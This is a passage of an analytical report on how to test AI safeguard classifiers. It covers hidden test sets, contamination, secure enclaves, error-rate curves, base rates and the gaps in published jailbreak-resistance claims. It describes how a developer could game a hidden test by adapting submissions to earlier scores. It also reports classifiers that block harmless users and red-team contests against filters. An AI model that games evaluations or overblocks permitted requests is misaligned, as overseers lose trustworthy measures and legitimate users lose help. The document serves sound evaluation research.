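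Another remedy is to score each developer against its own published policy. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how a tester might build the test items. The researchers extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents, including company guidelines and laws. For each rule, they had a language model with weak safeguards write examples that broke it, then generated matching examples that complied. Each example is labelled by whether it was meant to break the rule or comply with it, so nobody has to vote on what is harmful, but a label is wrong whenever the model failed to follow its instructions.

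Their results also show why it matters whose rules the tester uses. Llama Guard 4 caught about 76% of the violations in cybersecurity but only 4% of those under the EU AI Act. Suleymanov and colleagues had a similar result on jailbreak responses that people had labelled under the MLCommons rules. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which had those rules in its instructions, was right 92% of the time, against 82% for Llama Guard 4, which had a different list of rules. Suleymanov and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-OSS-Safeguard's strong result was to be expected. Testing each product against its own rules would remove this advantage.

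Scoring each classifier against its developer's own rules would also let developers set the standard they are tested on. A company that forbids very little would have few violations to miss, and two companies' scores would not be comparable. When a developer rewrites its rules, as Anthropic did for biology in August 2026, the tester would have to relabel the items, and the old and new scores would measure different things. A regulator could still use such a test to catch a company that doesn't enforce its own rules, but not to judge whether those rules are adequate.

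The remaining option is for governments, testers and developers to agree on a narrow common list of prohibited help, such as working instructions for a nerve agent or code for ransomware. People seem to agree more about plain cases. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, the kappa between human annotators and a model judge was 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.56 for tricky or ambiguous prompts. A narrow list would omit other harms, including fraud, harassment and most questions about self-harm. It would also still require judgement about borderline cases. The MLCommons-based rules prohibit help beyond "common knowledge", so someone has to decide whether a particular laboratory detail is already easy to find. Even with written rules, the three people who labelled the jailbreak responses for Suleymanov and colleagues were unanimous on about 88% of items on average,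 and on only 64% for Puzzler, an attack that hides the request in a set of clues.

For a regulator, the narrow list looks like the best of the three. It covers the harms most likely to affect people who never used the product, and no single developer can shorten it to improve its own score. Testers could leave disputed borderline cases out of the main score, as long as they publish how many there were and how each filter handled them.

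The objection about definitive answers is then much weaker, because evaluators only have to judge whether an exchange gives help that is on the list, not whether a prompt is misuse in general. The nurse, the administrator and the history student are all clearly asking for something else. If a weapons or cyberattack classifier blocks them, each block counts as a false positive, even if the developer intended it. The developer can argue that the extra caution is justified, but it can't reclassify those blocks as correct.

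## Test data that developers never see

Agreement on which prompts are harmful won't help a regulator much if the developer can study the test beforehand. Biometric testers prevent this with sequestered test data, which the evaluator holds and developers never see. But anyone can download a public benchmark, and a developer may train on it deliberately, or by accident because the web pages used for training often include copies.

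A developer can also keep a private test set. Outsiders can't train on it, but the developer can read its classifier's mistakes, correct them and test again on the same items, so a regulator gains little from the set's secrecy. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its June classifier came from the company's own testing.

### How NIST protects its photographs

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) set out the rules for developers in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*. Developers wrap their compiled software in a standard interface so that NIST can run every entry the same way. For a 2024 test of faces in video, NIST also asked developers to run their software on a validation package before submitting it. NIST repeats this run on its own machines and checks that the outputs match, which shows that the software works as it did for the developer. The validation images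 need not resemble the test images, so developers learn almost nothing about the test from them.

NIST then runs the software on the hidden photographs. It gives developers no training images and does not allow the software to adapt to the photographs it processes. Customers almost always use face recognition software as shipped, so if a program learned during the test, its score would not show the accuracy customers could expect.

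The software may use only the computer's main memory unless NIST permits more. If it tries to contact a server or open any other resource, NIST stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes all its test reports. A developer that tried to smuggle out a few photographs would therefore risk losing the results of its other algorithms too.

The developer receives only its results, and NIST limits how often it can get them. In 2019 NIST allowed one submission every four calendar months, partly to save computing time and partly to slow down developers who might tune their software to the test. NIST (2021) gave the same interval for face identification. The interval for verification is apparently shorter now, since Neurotechnology, a vendor, gives it as three months.

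Developers can prepare for the test without seeing the faces in it, because they know what kind of photograph to expect. Visa photographs follow a published standard, and NIST refers developers to a public sample of mugshots. A safeguard tester could likewise publish its list of the kinds of help that are prohibited, with a few example prompts, and keep the rest of the prompts hidden.

### How a hidden set wears out

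A developer can learn about a hidden test from its scores alone. Suppose a test has 10,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and a developer submits a program that gives each prompt a random but repeatable answer. It gets about 50% right, perhaps 50.4% or 49.7%. The developer does this with 100 different random programs and reverses all the answers of any that score below 50%, so every program ends up slightly better than chance on this test. The final entry takes a majority vote of the 100 programs. It would score about 53% on the hidden test but only 50% on new prompts, because its answers don't depend on whether a prompt is harmful.

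Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, analyse this problem for machine learning competitions. Let $n$ be the number of test items and $k$ the number of submissions. If a developer fixes every submission before seeing any scores, the error in the best score is of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log k}{n}}$$

If the developer uses earlier scores to design later submissions, the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow like

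$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

For $n$ = 10,000 and $k$ = 100, the formulas give about 0.02 for submissions fixed in advance and 0.10 for adaptive ones. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so they don't predict the error of an actual test. In the example with random programs, the vote gains about 3 percentage points, whereas picking the luckiest of the 100 programs gains a little over 1. The more important difference is that the vote's gain grows faster with the number of programs, reaching about 6 points with 400, while picking the luckiest still gains only about 1.5.

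At one submission every four months, a developer would need 33 years to make 100 submissions, while a developer with unlimited access to a test of its safeguard could make that many in a day. NIST may also introduce new photographs during those 33 years.

Blum and Hardt propose another solution, an algorithm called the Ladder. It releases a new score only when a submission beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score, so the developer learns almost nothing from small accidental gains. This works well for a competition, where only the best entry counts. But a regulator needs to know when a new version of a classifier is worse than the old one, and the Ladder would keep showing the old score, a problem that limiting submissions avoids.

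In practice, hidden tests seem to become unreliable with repeated use more slowly than the worst case allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers over 100 competitions on the platform Kaggle. Contestants could repeatedly check their progress against one set of data, but the organisers used a second set, only once, to decide the final ranking. Comparing the rankings on the two sets gave little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites a similar result for ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, where models kept nearly the same order when researchers tested them on new pictures.

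These results suggest that rankings hold up on new data, but every model's score can still fall. A regulator who wants to know what share of harmful requests gets through needs the score itself to be accurate.

In the Kaggle competitions that Blum and Hardt describe, contestants can download the test items, and the organiser withholds only the answers. This protects a test on face photographs or house prices quite well, but it does very little to protect a safeguard test, because the developer's staff can read the prompts and label them themselves. A safeguard tester therefore has to hide the prompts as well as the labels.

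### Safeguard classifiers on new prompts

Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, is common among language models. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found strong evidence of it in roughly half of 31 models. The evidence for safeguard classifiers is less direct, mostly drops in score on new prompts.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly downloadable safeguard classifiers, often called guardrails. The test used 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new prompts, many of which disguised a harmful request as business or research. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new ones was only 33.8%. One of IBM's models had the smallest drop, from 56.2%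 to 49.7%.

Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. A lenient classifier loses points on the new set because it has fewer harmless prompts to pass. A rough correction based on Young's figures assumes that the classifiers passed nearly all of those ten. On harmful prompts alone, Qwen3Guard's accuracy still falls from about 91% to 29%. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, whose overall accuracy dropped by 26 points, missed most of the harmful prompts in both sets, and its accuracy on them falls only from about 22% to 19%.

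The new prompts may also be harder or more ambiguous. In one, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get into a company's vendor database. A classifier that lets this question through is not obviously wrong, even though Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.89. Young acknowledges that the gap doesn't prove that anyone trained on the public prompts. Because there are so few new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, though Qwen3Guard's drop is far larger than that.

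Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, controlled for prompt difficulty by scoring the same prompts under two conditions. He collected 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts and trained simple probes on the activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In the usual test, he mixed the datasets, trained on most of the prompts and tested on the rest. In the stricter test, he left one whole dataset out of training and tested on it.

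Fomin measured the results by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 in the stricter one, so the share of such pairs that the probe put in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

The probes had apparently learned to recognize where a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could mark an office email from the Enron collection as harmless based on its style alone. A separate classifier trained to identify a prompt's dataset was right 96.6% of the time. The problem also affected five datasets that mixed malicious and harmless prompts, where accuracy was 12.5 points lower on average in the stricter test. Several standard techniques for making classifiers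 generalize did not close the gap.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports the most dramatic numbers, though its evidence is probably the weakest. A detector from the company ProtectAI had a perfect F1 score, a combined measure of catching attacks and avoiding false positives, on a benchmark that overlapped with public data. On 200 prompts it had not seen, its F1 score was zero, meaning it caught none of the harmful ones. But ProtectAI built the detector to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads. The unseen prompts came from a collection of harmful and harmless requests, so the test may not have measured what the detector was built to do.

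In Fomin's usual test, the probes' scores were inflated even though the probes hadn't been trained on the test prompts. Hiding individual prompts from developers is therefore not enough. At least some prompts in a hidden test should come from writers and sources whose style the developer hasn't had a chance to learn.

### Hidden tests that already exist for AI

MLCommons runs a chatbot test called AILuminate, which covers 12 categories of hazard. For each language, MLCommons has 12,000 public practice prompts and another 12,000 that it keeps private for the official test. According to its *Robust Assessment Standard*, several suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as required, and MLCommons divided them into the practice and official sets.

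When the practice and official test sets are drawn from one pool, they should be about equally difficult, so a system that does much better on the practice prompts has probably memorized some of them. But a developer can also learn the suppliers' style from the practice set, and the official test would not reveal this because the same suppliers wrote both sets.

MLCommons' *Technical Users*, a page for developers, describes an online practice test that uses about half of the full prompt set and the same private software as the official test to judge the answers. Developers may use the results internally but may not publish them under MLCommons' name. The practice test helps developers find faults before an official test. It also gives them the kind of repeated feedback that NIST limits to a few times a year.

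AILuminate judges the chatbot's answers, so a developer's score says little about the classifier by itself.

In July 2026, NIST began a voluntary program closer to its biometric tests, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests AI models on data that NIST keeps hidden. Organisations can submit either a model or an original dataset with a task to perform on it. According to the *AITE Overview*, NIST posts the results of every submitted system under the name of the organisation that sent it. NIST protects both models and data as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but unclassified material.

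The program started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST (2026) plans to develop it in four phases. In the current phase, NIST accepts very few outside tests and models while it works out its procedures. It will add a small number in the second phase, mainly to widen the range of tasks, and a large number in the third. In the fourth, it will keep adding tests to meet new needs, and it hopes eventually to have hundreds. NIST handles models first come, first served, and the leaderboard shows a measure of uncertainty with each score.

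In each of the three tests, a model receives images and text and answers in text. One test has 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons. Another has 10,000 trials on variants in the human genome, and the third has 3,000 trials on recognizing public safety events in images. None of the tests concerns safeguards, and NIST warns that scores on these tasks are not a guide to performance on new ones.

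In principle, a government body could supply AITE with a dataset of safeguard prompts. NIST would have to accept the dataset, and in the early phases it chooses datasets partly for how easy they are to add. Developers would then have to submit their classifiers, which is much harder for them than it was for face recognition vendors.

### When the test runs on the developer's servers

NIST can keep its test photographs hidden because developers send their software to NIST. Safeguard testers usually have to send their prompts to the developer, so a test set may no longer be hidden after one use.

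Giving the tester the classifier would solve this, and would work for classifiers that read only text. Young didn't need an arrangement with Meta or Alibaba because both companies had already released their classifiers. But Anthropic's probe can't run without Claude, and a tester who received only the second-stage classifier would be measuring a different system from the one people use. Someone could also steal the classifier from the tester and try jailbreaks against it in private, as often as they liked, without risking their account.

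A secure enclave lets a developer and an evaluator run a test without revealing the model or the prompts to each other. The enclave is a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software that is running. Before uploading anything, the developer and the evaluator each check that this fingerprint matches the software they agreed on. The developer then uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the prompts. The enclave runs the test only after both sides have approved the code, and the results go to the recipients they agreed on.

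Each side may want to hide some of its code from the other, but hidden code could in theory copy the prompts and send them out. Trask and colleagues therefore restrict the hidden code to approved functions that cannot communicate with the outside.

In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first double-blind test of a company's proprietary model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on reserved AILuminate prompts that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model on its own private prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the answers, and the testers could not see the model's weights. OpenMined,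 which supplied the software, had tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, but only on a public model and public questions.

The pilot still required trust. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google could not replace all its proprietary code with open code in time, so the evaluators could not inspect everything. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's own service also verified the fingerprint. An enclave protects its users unless the computer's owner and the chip maker collude, and here the owner was the company under test. The protection would be stronger if the enclave ran on a cloud unconnected to the developer.

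Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing overhead. Most of the difficulty lay in legal agreements and code review. The pilot used a small model on a single graphics processor and did not test a separate safeguard classifier. To test Anthropic's system in the same way, Anthropic would have to put Claude, the probe and the second classifier into the enclave together, and the largest models need many processors. Trask and colleagues describe that as their next step.

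The easiest remedy is for developers to promise not to keep the prompts. The EU has a code of practice for developers of advanced AI models, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as voluntary. Developers who sign it agree not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' permission. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) quotes this clause, along with Anthropic's statement that its external evaluators use settings under which the company keeps no data.

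An evaluator can't check whether a developer keeps its promise not to store test prompts, and even an honest developer may accidentally include them in its training data. The promise also prevents the evaluator from testing safeguards that depend on stored conversations. For example, Claude flags some conversations for people to investigate, which they can't do if the developer stores nothing during the test.

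Testers can also assume that the developer has seen every prompt they have used, and write new ones for each round. They then don't need to trust the developer between rounds, although it could still react to the prompts during a test that lasts for weeks. New prompts cost money, and people have to label them and may disagree about the labels. Scores from different rounds are also hard to compare, because this year's prompts may be harder than last year's. One solution is to retest older classifiers, as NIST does with algorithms in its biometric tests. When NIST gets a new set of photographs, it runs each developer's two most recent algorithms on it, and the change in the older algorithm's score shows how much the new photographs affect the results.

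Fresh prompts can also show whether a developer has kept its promise. The tester writes 2,000 harmful prompts, splits them randomly into two halves, and uses only the first half this year. Next year it runs the developer's current classifier on both halves. If the developer has learned nothing from the first half, the classifier should catch about the same share of each. At a catch rate of around 95%, a gap of more than about two percentage points would be hard to explain by chance. This check could still miss a smaller leak, and it requires the tester to reuse some old prompts.

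For most tests today, fresh prompts and a no-logging agreement look like the most practical combination. It works with the systems developers already run, and if a developer breaks the agreement, it compromises only the prompts from past rounds. Sealed environments are worth the extra trouble when the prompts are too sensitive to show the developer at all.

### Keeping prompts that could do harm

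Some prompts are dangerous to keep anywhere. Biometric testers have faced this problem with photographs of abused children. NIST (2015) announced CHEXIA-FACE, a test of how well software could find and recognize children's faces in such material, to help police identify victims and suspects. NIST could not give developers sample images, since possessing them is illegal in most places. Developers sent compiled software, as in other NIST tests. NIST later said that the Department of Homeland Security kept the photographs and never transferred any to NIST, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals*. Nobody had to make another copy for the test, because the photographs stayed with the agency that already held them for its own work.

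A similar arrangement could work for prompts about biological or chemical weapons. A government laboratory that already handles such information could store the prompts and run the test on site, if the developer agreed to send its system there or use an enclave. A question about a weapon is usually less dangerous than the answer, but testing an output or exchange classifier requires harmful answers too, and a collection of correct ones would be a manual for an attacker who stole it. The tester can reduce this danger by keeping few complete answers and using passages that are recognizably forbidden but omit a crucial step. Such passages may be easier or harder to classify than those in real use, which makes the test somewhat less realistic.

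Working jailbreaks are also dangerous to store, because a thief could use them on the live system. But unlike a description of a nerve agent, a jailbreak is much less useful to a thief once the developer has fixed the weakness. If testers write new items for each round, they could give the developer the old jailbreaks when the round ends.

Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to find problems with the test. The researchers in Biometric Update's article objected that government agencies had collected photographs of immigrants, people under arrest and abused children without their consent, and that NIST had used the photographs. They had to piece this together from public documents and freedom of information requests. A safeguard tester that used real users' conversations as harmless test items could face the same objection. Wrong labels can also go uncorrected for years in a set that only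 the tester may read. A second agency with access to the set could check a sample of the labels and the sources of the data while the prompts stayed secret.

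## Two error rates and the curve that joins them

Once a tester has hidden prompts and labels that officials accept, it can run a safeguard on them and count both the harmful exchanges the safeguard misses and the harmless ones it flags. The tester needs both counts because a useless filter can get a perfect score on the first by flagging everything, or on the second by flagging nothing.

### Counting each kind of error

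The two error rates are

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{harmless exchanges that the filter flags}}{\text{all harmless exchanges in the test}}$$

$$\text{false negative rate} = \frac{\text{harmful exchanges that the filter misses}}{\text{all harmful exchanges in the test}}$$

Biometric testers count pairs of samples instead of exchanges, and call the two fractions the false match rate and the false non-match rate.

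Both rates depend on what counts as one trial. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) separates errors per comparison from errors per transaction, because a door that allows three attempts admits an impostor if any one of them matches. Likewise, a chatbot filter that flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges would interrupt about 2% of harmless 20-exchange conversations if its errors were independent.

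The false negative rate also depends on which attacks go into the denominator. Wang and colleagues distinguish the share of attacks that get past the filter from the share that also get harmful help from the model behind it. The second share can be low just because the attacks were poor. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from a contest where they paid people to attack their system. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of the prompts. Ordinary safety training cut this to 14%, and adding the two classifiers cut it to 0.5%. Since most of these prompts would have failed without the classifiers, a fairer estimate of the classifiers' miss rate than 0.5% is 0.5 out of 14, or about 3.6%.

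### Drawing the curve

Suppose a filter gives ten harmless exchanges the scores 3, 8, 12, 15, 21, 28, 34, 47, 58 and 72, and five harmful ones 41, 55, 66, 80 and 91. At a threshold of 60 it flags one harmless exchange, the 72, and three harmful ones. Its false positive rate is 10% and its false negative rate is 40%. Other thresholds give other pairs:

| Threshold | Harmless flagged | Harmful missed | False positive rate | False negative rate |
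|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 0% | 60% |
| 60 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 20% |
| 40 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 30% | 0% |

Each row is an operating point. A detection error tradeoff (DET) curve shows the operating points for all thresholds, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the false negative rate on the vertical axis. To draw it, the tester sorts the scores and uses each one in turn as the threshold. With 15 exchanges the curve is a coarse staircase, but with many thousands it looks smooth. The better of two filters has the curve closer to the bottom left corner, where both rates are zero.

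On ordinary axes, all good systems would be bunched together in that corner. Mansfield and Wayman recommend logarithmic axes, on which the step from 0.01% to 0.1% is as long as the step from 1% to 10%. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so the first and last rows of the table would not appear on it. Leaving them out loses little information, because a filter that makes no errors on ten exchanges may still have a true error rate of several percent.

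*The DET Curve in Assessment of Detection Task Performance* (1997), by Martin, Doddington and colleagues, introduced the curve for tests of software that recognizes speakers and languages. Engineers had long used a similar plot, the ROC curve, which shows correct detections against false alarms, but the curves of good systems were too close together to tell apart easily. Martin and colleagues plotted errors on both axes and stretched the scale so that the curve becomes a straight line when both sets of scores follow bell curves. They argued that when a system can trade one error for the other, "a single performance number is inadequate".

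### Why NIST fixes one of the rates

A full curve is hard to rank, so NIST picks one point on it. It sets a very low false positive rate, finds the threshold at which each algorithm produces that rate, and compares how often the algorithms miss at those thresholds. This also makes the algorithms comparable even though each vendor uses its own scale for scores.

The fixed rate has to be low because the searches are large. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, mention background checks against databases of up to 100 million people. They criticize a popular research benchmark, Labeled Faces in the Wild, because it in effect tests matchers at the threshold where the two error rates are equal. That threshold makes the task easy because it allows a false match rate far too high for a large search.

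A miss rate can look very low when it is reported without its false positive rate. In searches through 12 million people, one NEC algorithm failed to rank the right person first in about 0.14% of searches. That figure applies no score threshold. Grother and colleagues found that for at least 5% of images, algorithms often ranked the right person first but with a score too weak to distinguish a true match from a false one. An agency that wants an automatic alarm would have to set its threshold above such scores and would miss many of those people.

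Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic use the same method for some comparisons. They set several classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, then ran them on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to jailbreak the system. The training data included no exchanges from these people. The best probe let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. This is one of the few published safeguard figures that comes with a matching refusal rate for harmless use, though it may overstate how well the probe works if many of the attacks would have failed without it.

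A rate that the tester fixes on one population can differ on another. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, even though all of them refused 0.1% of WildChat. Two complete Anthropic systems that shared the 0.1% setting refused 0.073% and 0.038% of the company's real traffic.

### When almost all traffic is harmless

How likely a flag is to be correct depends on both error rates and on the base rate, the share of real traffic that is harmful.

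Take a chatbot that handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful exchanges. A filter that catches 95% of them raises 95 correct flags. If it also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless exchanges, it raises about 10,000 false ones. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.94\%$$

On a test set that was half harmful, about 99.9% of the same filter's flags would be correct. Only the proportion of harmful content has changed, so a developer that reports the share of correct flags on a balanced test has said almost nothing about its live traffic.

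The filter in this example is still useful, because an exchange it flags is about 940 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. The flags are a good way to choose exchanges for review by a stronger classifier or a person. They would be a very poor basis for suspending accounts automatically, since more than 99 in 100 would be on harmless exchanges. For half of the flags to be right, the filter could flag only about 95 harmless exchanges a day, a false positive rate of roughly 0.001%.

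A test that assumes too high a base rate of attacks can also make a system look too weak. Bonastre and colleagues describe a voice recognition system that had an equal error rate of 2.5% against ordinary impostors and over 50% when every impostor used the most effective synthetic speech. They warn that the second figure is too pessimistic unless such attacks are common. The true base rate of harmful exchanges with a chatbot is hard to know, because the developer would have to find the ones its filter missed.

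### How summary scores pick the wrong filter

The equal error rate is the value of both rates at the threshold where they coincide, 20% in the small example above. Bonastre and colleagues call it a compact summary of how well a classifier separates two kinds of input, but note that ISO standards now deprecate it. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. F1 combines the harmful items a filter catches with both kinds of error:

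$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{caught}}{2 \times \text{caught} + \text{missed} + \text{false flags}}$$

Two hypothetical filters show how all three can mislead. A tester runs each filter at its developer's threshold on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, then works out what would happen on the chatbot with 10 million exchanges a day.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate | 3% | 4% |
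| Harmless flagged at the developer's threshold | 2% | 0.1% |
| Harmful missed at the developer's threshold | 5% | 10% |
| Accuracy on the test | 96.5% | 95.0% |
| F1 on the test | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| False flags a day on the chatbot | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful missed if the filter may flag only 0.1% of harmless prompts | 40% | 10% |

Filter A does better than B on all three summary scores. On the chatbot, it would catch five more harmful exchanges a day than B but would also raise 190,000 more false flags. If the developer raised A's threshold to bring its false flags down to B's level, A would miss four times as many harmful exchanges. Someone protecting a small laboratory's internal system might reasonably choose A, but B is clearly better for a public chatbot.

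Accuracy is less useful for judging filters when harm is rare. On the chatbot, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate, which is more accurate than both A and B.

F1 is nevertheless the usual measure in research on filters. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents ARBITER, a filter that generates arguments for both a safe and an unsafe reading of a prompt before classifying it. The paper's main tables rank ARBITER against other filters by F1 alone, and an appendix gives further measures. ARBITER scores 89.1 out of 100 on one test set. If half of the prompts in such a test were harmful, that score could come from a filter that never flags a harmless prompt and misses about 20% of harmful ones, or from one that catches every harmful prompt but flags about 24% of harmless ones, which is too many for any company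 to offer it to the public.

### How many prompts a test needs

A test with no errors only puts an upper bound on the error rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $N$ independent trials is $(1-p)^N$, which is 5% when $p$ is about $3/N$. So after $N$ trials with no errors, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most about $3/N$, a result known as the "rule of 3". A filter that flags none of 300 harmless prompts may still have a false positive rate of 1%, which would mean 100,000 false flags a day on the chatbot above.

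When a test produces errors, Mansfield and Wayman use a "rule of 30" that they credit to the speech researcher George Doddington. A tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. At the same confidence level, a margin of 50% requires 11 errors and a margin of 10% requires 260.

A tester therefore needs about 30,000 harmless prompts to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%, but only 600 harmful ones to measure a false negative rate of 5%. Measuring the 0.001% false positive rate at which half of the chatbot's flags would be right takes 3 million harmless prompts. People could not label that many by hand, so they would have to check only the flagged ones.

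Both rules are routine in biometrics. They appear in an annex to ISO/IEC 19795-1, the international standard for biometric testing, in the edition from BSI (2006), the British standards body. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, includes the rule of 3 for false acceptances and false rejections in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2019). NIST has so much data that even the lowest miss rate in its 2019 identification results, 0.038%, comes from 58 misses in 154,549 searches.

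Both rules assume that the trials are independent, and Mansfield and Wayman call them over-optimistic for that reason. A tester learns less from ten pairs of samples from each of 100 people than from one pair from each of 1,000 people. Prompts have the same problem, since a thousand rewordings of one jailbreak will mostly succeed or fail together. In Anthropic's contest, the attackers all tried to get answers to the same ten questions. Four of their reports contained a sufficiently detailed answer to the hardest question, and more than 30 contained one to the easiest. A different set of ten questions could have produced quite different results, however many attempts people made.

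Poh, Martin and Bengio (2005), in *Performance Generalization in Biometric Authentication Using Joint User-Specific and Sample Bootstraps*, similarly point out that DET curves depend on the particular samples and on the number and mix of people in the database. Testers usually estimate the resulting uncertainty with the bootstrap. The tester draws people at random from the original test, allowing repeats, then draws from each person's samples in the same way and recalculates the error rate. After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval. For a safeguard, the tester could draw the underlying questions and attack methods first and the individual prompts second. The interval would be wider than the simple rules suggest and would reflect the uncertainty more accurately.

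### Published claims against this standard

A regulator can use a claim about a filter if the claim gives both error rates at the same threshold, describes the test population for each, and includes an interval or at least the number of errors. Five prominent results from 2025 and 2026 each omit at least one of these.

| System | Harmless use | Harmful use | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype that people attacked (Sharma and colleagues) | Refused about 44% of traffic | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours | A miss rate |
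| Later chemical weapons classifiers (Sharma and colleagues) | Refused 0.38% more of traffic | Under 5% of held-out jailbreaks succeeded | A wider range of questions; more refusals to count |
| Two-stage system with a probe (Cunningham and colleagues) | Flagged 0.05% of traffic | One serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts | A miss rate at the same threshold; an interval |
| Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, June 2026 | Flags benign coding "more often" | Blocks one technique over 99% of the time | A false positive rate; the number of attempts; the threshold |
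| GPT-4 as a filter (*The bitter lesson of misuse detection*) | Flagged 1.5% of 330 prompts | Missed about 13% | More harmless prompts; other thresholds |

The first two rows come from the same paper, whose abstract gives the 3,000 hours and the 0.38% close together. Sharma and colleagues say openly that these results belong to different systems. The prototype resisted its attackers but refused almost half of ordinary traffic. The later classifiers refused far less, but they covered only chemical weapons, and no contest participants had targeted them. Quoting the two figures together describes an operating point that neither system had. When the researchers applied their later method to the prototype's original, broader rules, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

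The 0.38% also represents only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues do draw 95% error bars on their charts, which is more than most papers on filters offer.

Cunningham and colleagues' 0.05% is better founded, because they measured it on a month of real traffic. Some of the flags were presumably correct, so the false positive rate should be no higher than about 0.05%. In its public summary, Anthropic goes beyond the paper by describing the figure as the refusal rate "on harmless queries" and as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the 0.38% was an increase in refusals on a sample of conversations with an older model. In the paper's comparison, Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the drop was about 32%. Two intermediate systems refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

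The paper gives no miss rate for the final system on harmful requests. It counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Attackers found one in 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the rebuilt older design. If the final system were as weak as the older one, attackers would have found 3.7 on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time, assuming attempts are independent. The comparison with the previous two-stage system is weaker evidence, because that system had five vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, and at that rate attackers would find one or none nearly half the time. The final system may well be the strongest, but these counts are too small to establish that.

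By the rule of 3, Anthropic would have needed at least about 300 varied attempts, all blocked, to be 95% confident that the June classifier's block rate was over 99%.

### BELLS and the general models

The last row of the table comes from BELLS, a benchmark by a French nonprofit, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA. In early 2025 the nonprofit's researchers compared five specialized filters with six general language models, which they told to answer 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one. The general models took the top six places. GPT-4 came first and caught about 87% of harmful prompts, whether or not they were disguised as jailbreaks.

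The ranking uses a single score:

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,(\text{direct requests caught}) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,(\text{jailbreaks caught}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \text{false positive rate})$$

The score gives half of its weight to false positives, so a filter that flags nothing scores 0.5. A filter can make up for one extra percentage point of false positives by catching one percentage point more harmful prompts on average. Grok 2 flagged 7.2% of harmless prompts and came second, while DeepSeek V3 flagged 0.7% and came fifth. On the chatbot with 10 million exchanges a day, Grok 2 would produce 720,000 false flags and DeepSeek V3 would produce 70,000. Grok 2 did catch more harmful prompts, but few companies running such a chatbot would choose it.

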